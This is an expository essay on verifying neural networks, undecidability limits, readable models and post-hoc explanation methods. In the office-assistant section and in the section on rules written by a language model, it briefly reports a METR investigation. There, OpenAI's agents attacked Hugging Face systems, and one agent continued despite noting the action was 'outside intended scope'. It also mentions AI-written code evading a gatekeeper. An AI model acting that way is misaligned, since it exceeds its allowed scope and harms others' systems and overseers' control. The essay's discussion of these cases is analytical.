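NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which may be rare. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 networks of roughly this kind from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved every one of them within the time limit.

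### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Manino's puzzles were part of an annual contest between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that thirteen tools tried to settle 3,373 claims in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It uses linear bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases where necessary. The contest is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools, and the main track that year had 16 sets of problems, compared with 24 in 2026.

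These are the winner's results on six of the sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
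| Small-image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 claims about it. But each claim concerned altered versions of a single photograph, and some allowed only one pixel to change. With so little variation in the input, many units can't change sign, so the verifier doesn't need to split them into cases. Some other large networks in the contest, with up to 67 or 68 million parameters, had only two or five inputs that could vary. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller than VGG-16, but nobody proved any claims about them.

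The vision transformers show how hard it can be to prove properties of a different design. They have just two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Each claim was that the label of one picture would stay the same if no colour value changed by more than 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file. The set's organisers had left out pictures for which they could easily find a proof or a counterexample. The winner proved 123 of the 200 claims. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this may not be a real advance. Ladner and colleagues warn that a set with so few known counterexamples may not expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

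NeuralSAT also gave 94 incorrect results and the winner gave one, though some of these may have been faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its makers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108 claims with no recorded errors. The organisers can catch a false proof only if someone produces a valid counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer rounds its numbers.

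Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but accuracy falls as the guarantee gets stronger. One of the contest's image classifiers trained this way labelled 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct labels under any change of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

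### From pictures to text

Llama-3.2-3B, the small language model used in the experiments on hidden behaviour described earlier, has about 3 billion parameters, roughly 40,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. The leading commercial models are larger still, although their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

Size is only part of the problem. A transformer's attention units multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, so a verifier needs bounds on products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy ≤ x and also xy ≤ y. An older method always uses the same one of these bounds, even when the other is tighter. Taking whichever is smaller would be better, but the smaller of two numbers isn't a linear expression, and combining many of them makes the work grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed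 Abstraction Refinement*, get round this by rewriting such choices with ReLU. For example, the smaller of x and y is

x − relu(x − y)

Good linear bounds for ReLU already exist, and verifiers can use them here. The three researchers tested the method on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, and it gave tighter results than the older method on most of the claims. They still describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

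*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates about a network's internal workings to larger, pretrained language models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. So 76,000 parameters is not an upper limit, although a certificate about part of a model's workings is much narrower than a guarantee about its behavior.

Text adds a theoretical obstacle. An image classifier has a fixed number of inputs, but a text can be any length, so there is no fixed list of cases to split. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that verifying simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means that on the hardest problems, any general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In this idealisation, each attention unit takes information from exactly one earlier or later position, whereas real ones blend information from many. For transformers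 in general the problem is *undecidable*, so no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a readable substitute for the network, a program written in a small language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count symbols and compare the counts, and the language seems to capture much of what transformers can learn. One program, for example, checks whether brackets match by counting opening and closing brackets. The researchers translated such programs into a form that existing industrial tools can verify, and also had a computer find programs from examples. The two steps together took at most 300 seconds on each test problem, even though verifying C-RASP programs is also undecidable in general. A proof about a program applies to a transformer trained on the same examples only if someone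 also shows that the two always agree.

### Programs in general

A language model that can write and run code can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so the relevant limit is Rice's theorem (1953). If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

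Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI, which must never "open the safe". One program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. More generally, someone could write a program that runs any other program and opens the safe if that program stops. A gatekeeper that was always right could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

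If a program is forbidden to open a safe, seeing it do so proves that it broke the rule, although watching can't clear every program that obeys. With a duty such as "always answer eventually", seeing that a program hasn't answered yet doesn't prove a violation, because it might still answer. If the rule covers only the first T steps, a gatekeeper can check it for every program, but for some programs this takes about as long as running them for all T steps.

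These theorems rule out only a single procedure that works for all programs, so a particular program can still be provably safe. A gatekeeper can also reject every program it can't verify, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from specially constructed cases rather than typical ones. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI that writes code to get past the check.

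Melo and colleagues (2025) gave a more ambitious reply, arguing that we can avoid the undecidability by building AI systems only from verified parts and guaranteeing that they always halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this helps only with one fixed system. If the system can rewrite itself, its makers need a guarantee for every finite system it might become, and another theorem, which Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, rules out a general procedure for that.

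His objection works against a certificate issued once and relied on forever. It doesn't rule out verifying each new version before running it, and he accepts that a single fixed system can be verifiable in principle. He also concludes that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time, but this follows only if one algorithm must get every case right. Developers only need to find a capable system that they can verify.

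The reply of Melo and colleagues faces a more practical difficulty. The number of possible inputs is finite but enormous. If a model accepts up to 1,000 tokens and there are 100,000 different tokens, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Nobody has built a capable language model out of verified parts, and someone would also have to show that the parts remain safe when combined.

### What the proofs are about

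Even if faster verifiers removed all these obstacles, people would still have to supply the claims, and those in the contest are far from a full account of what anyone wants. For example, people who buy an image classifier want more from it than labels that stay the same under a change of 1/255.

The sentence filters from the contest show how much a proven property can differ from what we intend. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, and one filter is meant to recognise such questions. Its makers took a question, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used another network to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The claim was that the filter recognises every point in the box as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

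A proof of this claim does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 refutations may not correspond to any real mistake. The proof also relies on the network that turned sentences into numbers, without verifying it. Even if the chatbot recognises the question, it still has to answer truthfully.

The property that asthma never lowers the pneumonia network's predicted risk is a better candidate for proof. The contest included similar claims, that a larger input must give a larger output, and the winner proved all 194 claims in a set containing some of them. A network with 600 weights would probably be easy by comparison. So once somebody had thought to check asthma, a modern hospital could probably have proved whether the network had this property.

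### Five things a system might follow

"What people want" is ambiguous. In a 2020 paper that Großmann discusses, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished five things that an AI system might follow. They are, roughly, people's instructions (what they said), intentions (what they meant), preferences (what they would choose), interests (what is good for them) and values (what is right). Whoever writes a specification has to choose one of these or some mixture of them, and a proof can't establish which to choose.

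Großmann also points out that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that the word "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an accident, people can therefore describe almost any harm as "unintended" and conclude that the system was misaligned. In his example, an AI system invents the transformer in 2000, which everyone at the time would have welcomed. If transformers later caused great harm, someone judging by results could call that system misaligned. He recommends setting the target beforehand, just as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time.

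This is a serious problem for anyone who counts unwritten wishes as part of an intention. But people can have a wish before they see the outcome, even if they never wrote it down. The pneumonia doctors would have said no if asked in advance whether asthma should count in favour of sending a patient home. A reasonable test is whether the people responsible would have given the same answer before they knew the outcome. Many cases pass this test easily, but not all do.

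### A collision-avoidance network

The aircraft networks in the contest, known as ACAS Xu, advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and each of the five outputs is a score for one piece of advice. One of the original properties from 2017 is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Early verifiers took seconds to days to check such claims and never finished some of them. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims within 116 seconds each.

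Gabriel's five targets largely coincide here. Pilots, passengers and regulators all want the aircraft not to collide, and would have said so beforehand. Pilots may also want fewer unnecessary alarms, but engineers can state that as a number and argue about it openly. After a crash, investigators could compare the network's advice with the written properties without guessing what its makers intended.

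Even so, the ten properties do not guarantee that aircraft will avoid collisions. Each concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them and depends on how the aircraft respond. Another set of problems in the contest deals with this for much simpler devices. Each problem combines a controller with a mathematical model of the device's motion, and the task is to determine whether the device stays safe from every permitted starting state. The winner proved six of the 12 safety claims and disproved the other six, but the systems had only two to six state variables. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the motion, and it can't protect against a broken sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice.

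Premise 3 is therefore too strong for systems like this one. Proof can cover much of what people intend when a few measurements describe the situation and engineers can write the danger as an equation. The remaining doubts are about the physical model and the sensors, and engineers also face these in systems without learned parts.

### An office assistant

Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant, which has access to her email and calendar, to clear her Friday afternoon. The calendar shows a budget meeting, a medical appointment, and an interview with a job candidate who is travelling from another city.

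Her instruction covers the budget meeting, the interview and the medical appointment. She intended to free up time to finish a report, and had forgotten the interview. Going by her past choices, she prefers to postpone medical appointments when she is busy, but keeping this one is in her interest. She values fairness to the candidate, which is a reason to leave the interview alone even if cancelling it would suit her. The assistant should cancel everything, only the budget meeting, or some other combination, depending on whether it is meant to follow her instruction, intention, preferences, interests or values.

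Her company could state some useful properties precisely, such as that the assistant never sends a file outside the company without approval. It could enforce that one by checking each action before it takes effect, without proving anything about the model. But there is no obvious way to express "cancel only what she would want cancelled" as an input region and an output condition. The region would have to include every calendar and every message that could bear on the decision, and the condition would have to include her judgement about each.

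Großmann's worry applies here too. Suppose the assistant cancels the interview, the candidate takes another job, and the manager says she never intended this. She might have praised the assistant for the same action if the candidate had turned out to be a fraud. Asking what she would have said beforehand helps only if she had a settled view, and people have no view on many such details until somebody raises the question. People's views can also change, partly because they get used to what the assistant does.

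This doesn't make all talk of violated intentions arbitrary. Großmann himself quotes a 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. The limit was clear enough for the agent to describe it before anyone knew the outcome.

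The cancelled interview is less clear, and so are many decisions people would like to hand over to such an assistant. The manager could settle the question in advance by requiring her approval for every cancellation, but then she would be doing much of the work she wanted the assistant to take over.

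## Models simple enough to read, and whether one always exists

Premise 4 is that the explanations people recover from a trained model are not faithful and complete enough to make up for the limits of testing and proof. One response is to use only models that people can read from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading advocate of this approach, partly because she distrusts explanations produced after the fact. She argues that in fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, readable models are usually as accurate as unreadable ones. If she is right, premise 4 may be true of neural networks but irrelevant to many of the decisions people worry about most.

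### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that a computer tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. An invented example for pneumonia is "if blood oxygen is below 90%, admit; otherwise, if the patient is over 75 and has heart failure, admit; otherwise, send home". Anyone can read the list from the top to see why a patient was sent home. A *decision tree* is similar, but either answer to a question can lead to more questions.

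A *scoring system* adds up a few whole numbers. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give one for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Patients get 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, another 2 for a BMI of at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point may need a diagnostic test. A doctor can work out that every man with a BMI of 30 or more screens positive, while a woman under 60 does so only if she has high blood pressure and a BMI of at least 40. A doctor who thinks this misses too many younger women can see that the −6 is the obvious number to change.

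*Generalized additive models* replace the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. Each fᵢ is a curve showing how much one finding xᵢ adds or subtracts, and β₀ is a constant. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which these contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. The 2015 pneumonia model had this form.

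Suppose such a model predicts deaths from heart disease, and its curve for blood pressure rises steadily up to a reading of 180 and then drops by 0.7. A doctor would notice the drop on the graph and might suspect that patients with extreme readings had received urgent treatment. She could replace the drop with a level line. For a patient above 180 whose predicted risk had been 10%, the prediction would rise to about 18%, while predictions for patients below 180 would not change. She would also have to check the curves for related findings, such as medication, which could contain part of the same pattern. Deleting blood pressure and refitting the model could make things worse, because the pattern might then move into those other curves.

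### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin's argument starts from an observation of Breiman's, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this after *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. If F is the set of all models of some kind, L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, and θ is a small extra loss that people are willing to accept, then

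Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ }

The larger the set of accurate models is, the more likely it seems that some of them are simple enough to read. Suppose that 1% of all models are accurate. If readable models were a random sample of all models, then 460 readable models would include at least one accurate model with 99% probability, because 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove results of this type but acknowledge that random sampling is artificial. They also have a more realistic theorem, which guarantees accurate simple models under three conditions:

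1. Similar models have similar losses.
2. Every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models.

The guarantee depends mainly on condition 2. If the best complex model closely resembles a simple one, and similar models have similar losses, then an accurate simple model exists however few other good models there are. A larger Rashomon set mainly increases the number of simple models that the theorem guarantees. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of the conditions are hard to check on real data. They suggest instead that if several different learning methods score about the same on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and a readable model is worth searching for. On all 52 public datasets they tried, making decision trees deeper or polynomials more complex reduced the error only up to a point.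 After that, the error hardly changed and the share of good models shrank.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Noise means that the same inputs can go with different outcomes, as when two patients have identical records and only one dies. It makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to another, so a complex model is more likely to fit accidents of its sample and do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to simpler models, and a larger fraction of these simpler models perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that this holds even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst still has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise.

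In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin went further. She said that data about loans, crime and many healthcare problems are so noisy that "they can't support that level of complexity", so simple models do as well as complex ones under very general conditions. But noise limits every model, so equal accuracy may just mean that both kinds are equally poor.

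### How the comparisons came out

Rudin came to this view while working with a team to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York City's power grid. Their records included dispatchers' notes and cable data going back to the 1880s. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. This is good evidence that readability helps people find mistakes, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of the finished models, because a complex model might also have improved if retrained on the corrected data.

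Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported in his 2001 reply to Breiman that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin argues that it is the norm and that Breiman had compared complex models only with very limited simple ones, such as linear models. That could explain Breiman's hepatitis result, in which a random forest easily beat logistic regression. In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount, which Rudin thinks is wrong for any medical or criminal justice model.

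COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is another of her examples. Courts across the United States use it in bail, parole and sentencing decisions. Its formula is secret and can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected people's scores. Yet Rudin and colleagues write that it seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree with only a couple of variables.

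All these comparisons come from people who build readable models, and they use tables of data in which each column has a meaning. For that kind of data, their results agree with those of the pneumonia project, where readable models came close to the network's accuracy on the large dataset.

A large Rashomon set also has a disadvantage, because two equally accurate models can disagree about the same defendant, whose freedom may then depend on which one a developer happened to choose. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem in predictions of reoffending. A variable can also matter a great deal in one good model and not at all in another, so reading a single accurate model is a poor way to learn what causes crime. Rudin and colleagues recommend building many readable models and asking experts to choose between them, which at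 least lets the experts see what they are choosing.

### Rules written by a language model

Someone still has to find the readable model, and language models have become good at this. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER that builds a classifier one rule at a time:

1. Draw up to 100 labelled examples, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong.
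2. Ask a language model to write one rule, as a short piece of code, that picks out a group of mostly positive examples.
3. Test the rule on all the training data. Keep it if it helps, with a weight α that depends on how reliable it is.
4. Increase the importance of the examples that are still wrong, and repeat.

To classify a new case x, a computer adds up the weights of the rules that apply to it:

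F(x) = b + Σ αₜ rₜ(x)

Each rₜ(x) is 1 if rule t applies and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a starting value that usually favours the negative answer. The prediction is positive if F(x) is above 0. The language model that wrote the rules is opaque, but it takes no part in this step, so a person who reads the rules has read everything that determines the prediction. A typical set had about 5 to 14 rules.

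The researchers compared this with SLIPPER, an older program that uses the same procedure but finds its rules by a mechanical search. They used seven tables of data on subjects such as income, strokes and reoffending. With 1,200 training examples, and with both methods given only 100 at a time, the language model's rules misclassified 22.5% of new cases and the search's rules 23.4%. With 2,000 examples, the search had an error of 21.3% when it could use all of them at once, compared with 22.2% for a version of CLIPPER that could check its rules against the full data. The language model had a much larger advantage on text. Across five collections of messages and reviews, its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for the search, even though both methods' rules could test only for the presence of words.

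Background knowledge seems to account for part of this advantage. When the researchers replaced names such as "age" with meaningless labels in eight tables, CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. These comparisons are between readable models, so they do not measure how much accuracy people lose by choosing rules over an opaque network.

Kumar and colleagues also point to a use of such rules in AI safety. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, its staff worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying the attacking agents' messages. They chose this over having a language model classify the messages directly because they had found that language models tended to describe the attacking agents' behaviour too charitably.

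### Functions with no short description

However good the search, some functions are too complicated for any readable model to match. Simple counting proves this. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and a function assigns yes or no to each of them, so the number of different functions is

2^1,048,576

Now suppose that a readable description can use at most 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary text. The number of such descriptions is

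1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^1000 = 2^1001 − 1

as Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, notes in a general form. Each description picks out at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2^1,047,575 has a description this short. This is true in any language that people fix beforehand. Allowing a million bits, about the length of a short book, hardly helps, since fewer than one function in 2^48,000 would have a description.

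Approximate descriptions don't help much either. For any given function, fewer than 2^850,700 functions differ from it on at most a quarter of the combinations. Descriptions of up to 1,000 bits that may be wrong on up to a quarter of the combinations therefore cover at most 2^851,701 functions, still a vanishingly small share of all functions.

But almost all the functions in this count are random tables, which no model could learn from data. If a coin toss had decided each of the 1,048,576 answers, a model that had seen half of them could only guess the rest. So when a model predicts new cases well, its accuracy is evidence that the function it has learned is not random.

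A model is itself a description of the function it computes. The pneumonia network had about 600 weights, which take about 19,200 bits to store at 32 bits each, while a full table of its answers would need trillions of entries. So whatever the network learned has a fairly short description, and the counting argument gives no reason to think that a readable one is impossible.

The argument doesn't show how much shorter than the network a description could be. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, takes up about 48 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. A one-line formula describes the force of gravity, but there may be no such formula for the early signs of schizophrenia, and there is almost certainly none for the rules of ordinary language. A short description can also be unreadable, since six hundred numbers fit on a page or two and still mean nothing to a doctor.

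### Images and language

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and text, as she largely accepts. One reason is that these problems have little noise in her sense. In her example, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can keep improving until it is almost always right. The Rashomon set may then contain few or no simple models.

Pixels and words are also the wrong kind of input for a scoring system or a set of curves. Unlike blood pressure, the brightness of a single pixel doesn't mean anything on its own, and moving the camera slightly changes thousands of pixels without changing what is in the picture. Words do have meanings of their own, but they affect one another's meanings. An additive model with one term per word would add a score for "not" to a score for "good", so it could not represent that "not" reverses "good" but barely affects a word three sentences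 later.

For images, Rudin and colleagues favour a different sort of readable model, such as a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs and displaying the matches. They report that such networks can be as accurate as opaque ones, even on difficult benchmarks. But people can see only which parts matched. The network still uses layers of weights that nobody can read to calculate whether two parts are alike, so it is at best partly readable.

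Researchers disagree more sharply about language models. In the August interview with AIhub, Rudin said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Two months earlier, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) had proposed a definition in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They call a model interpretable to a person if it uses concepts in the same sense as that person, those concepts alone determine its output, and it combines them in ways the person can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail the last requirement. They report that language models they built to meet these requirements performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

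If this result holds for the most capable models, Rudin's remark will soon be out of date. However, matching an equivalent opaque model is a lower standard. A model that writes software, drafts contracts and discusses medicine would need an enormous number of concepts, and it is far from clear that a person could follow how it combined them.

### How long an accurate explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies to language models as well as to simpler systems. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer y for an input x. Let C(y | x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x, known as *Kolmogorov complexity*. Apart from a constant and some logarithmic terms,

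−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x)

The first term grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, and it is 0 if that probability is 1. A *completely faithful* explanation, as they define it, must allow a computer to calculate all the model's probabilities for that input. Given those probabilities, −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits are enough to single out y. The explanation and the extra bits together are therefore a program for producing y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

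Suppose a model reliably recites a novel when given the title. Its surprise is close to 0, so a completely faithful explanation must be about as long as the compressed text of the novel. Now suppose someone asks a model for the results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program for the actual results is usually about 1,000 bits long, but the model's surprise is also 1,000 bits, so one line stating that the coin is fair can explain the model completely. The inequality therefore requires long explanations only where a model predicts complicated answers well, not where the complication is noise.

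Suzuki and Wang conclude that good performance in a complex environment is incompatible with a short, completely faithful explanation. They acknowledge that they can only hypothesise that real environments are complex enough, because nobody can calculate C for them. The theorem also does not apply to explanations that are slightly incomplete. The explanation "it has memorised the novel" is useless for reproducing the text, but it may be all that a publisher's lawyer needs to know. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

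Rao considers how explanations grow when some error is allowed. He proves that an explanation much shorter than the shortest program for a model must differ from the model on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition, and that input may never occur.

Another theorem is more informative and concerns smooth functions, whose output cannot change faster than some rate M as the inputs change. Suppose there are d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Divide the space of inputs into small cells, and describe the function by listing its value at the centre of each. To keep the error below δ, the number of cells needed is about

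(M√d / 2δ)^d

With M = 1 and an error of 0.05, two inputs require 225 cells, while ten inputs require about 10¹⁵. Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by about 4 for two inputs and about 1,000 for ten.

This is an upper limit, because a list of cells is a crude explanation. The average of ten inputs, for example, is a smooth function with a four-word description. The theorem shows that smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a short explanation, at least by this method, but it doesn't prove that models with many inputs need long ones.

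### The cost of finding a short description

Even when a short description exists, it may be hard to find. No program can find the shortest description of every function, because the candidate descriptions are themselves programs, and no program can always tell which of them will ever stop running.

Restricting the search to decision trees removes that obstacle, but the search can still be slow. Rudin and colleagues note that finding the best tree is NP-complete, like verifying a ReLU network. In 2021, the best programs took up to about ten minutes on thousands of records with tens of yes-or-no features, and their running time often grew exponentially with the number of features. Finding a scoring system of similar size could take an hour. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is a quicker way to get one, but it can ruin the predictions, because dozens of small weights that matter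 together can all become 0.

But a hospital needs only a good tree, not necessarily the best one. By 2025, according to Rudin, programs could find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. Listing all the good trees, so that experts can choose between them, still takes an immense amount of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is orders of magnitude faster and regularly finds almost all the good trees.

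A failed search does not prove that no readable model exists. CART, a tree-building program, chooses one question at a time and never revises its earlier choices. On a standard test problem called Monk 2, it produced a tree with 16 endpoints that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly. A program that searched for the best balance of accuracy and size found a tree with 9 endpoints that classified 73.2% correctly. Monk 2 is an artificial problem in which the correct answer is yes whenever exactly two of the six features have their first value. That rule fits in a sentence, but it is awkward to write as a tree, because a tree tests one feature at a time and cannot simply count. Someone who had tried only these two programs might have concluded that the problem was too complicated for a readable model to do much better.

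## Explanations given for single decisions

Many opaque models are already in use, and their owners are unlikely to replace them all with readable ones. People who deal with such a model often want to know only why it made one decision, such as refusing a loan or giving a patient a low risk score. Researchers have invented many methods for producing an explanation of a single output after the model has given it. An explanation of one decision could be short even if the whole model is too complicated to describe, so premise 4 might be false for single decisions.

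### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It relies on the fact that many complicated functions are nearly straight over a small enough range. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. Suppose a program has to tell whether a newsgroup post is about atheism or Christianity. To explain its answer for one post, LIME does the following:

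1. List the parts of the input that a person would recognise, here the words.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few words, perhaps six or ten, that best matches the recorded outputs.

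If f(z) is the model's output for a copy z, g(z) is the value of the weighted sum, and π(z) is the weight of the copy, the last step makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The words in g and their weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

To test whether such explanations are faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to readable classifiers that used at most ten words to classify any one book or DVD review. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but it can't explain every decision. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is in all of them. A model may also be so nonlinear, even close to the case in question, that no weighted sum fits it, though the user can at least measure how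 bad the fit is.

### Shapley values

LIME's answers depend on choices its designers made by judgement, such as how quickly the weights fall. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a more principled method called SHAP. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose a risk score depends on two findings, fever and low blood oxygen, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

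f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 4, f(0,1) = 6, f(1,1) = 10

A patient with fever and low oxygen has a score of 10. Her score would be 0 with neither finding, 4 with fever alone and 6 with low oxygen alone. The Shapley value of a finding is the change in the score when that finding is added, averaged over all the orders in which the findings can be added one at a time. In both orders, adding fever raises the score by 4 and adding low oxygen raises it by 6, so these are their Shapley values.

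With M features, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing the credit that meets three requirements. The credits must add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

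Forty-six findings, as in the pneumonia study, have about 70 trillion combinations, so in practice the software estimates the credits from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's procedure gives the exact Shapley values if the copies are weighted correctly, which makes the estimates more efficient.

Deciding what "absent" means is harder. Most models can't run with a finding left out, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. If it ignores how findings are related, it may run the model on impossible cases, such as pregnant men. If it accounts for those relationships, it calculates a different quantity. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that people usually leave this choice to the software's default setting.

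### What a credit leaves out

In the fever example, the credits describe the model perfectly because the two findings simply add up. Other models can give this patient the same score and the same credits:

| Model | Neither | Fever only | Low oxygen only | Both | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 and 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 and 6 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 and 6 |

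If a doctor brought the fever down, the patient's score would be 6 in model A, 2 in model B and 11 in model C. Her score would go up in model C, even though fever had a credit of +4, because a credit averages over situations and she is in only one of them. A credit can also be 0 for a finding that matters, as it would be if fever added 5 points on its own and took away 5 when oxygen was low.

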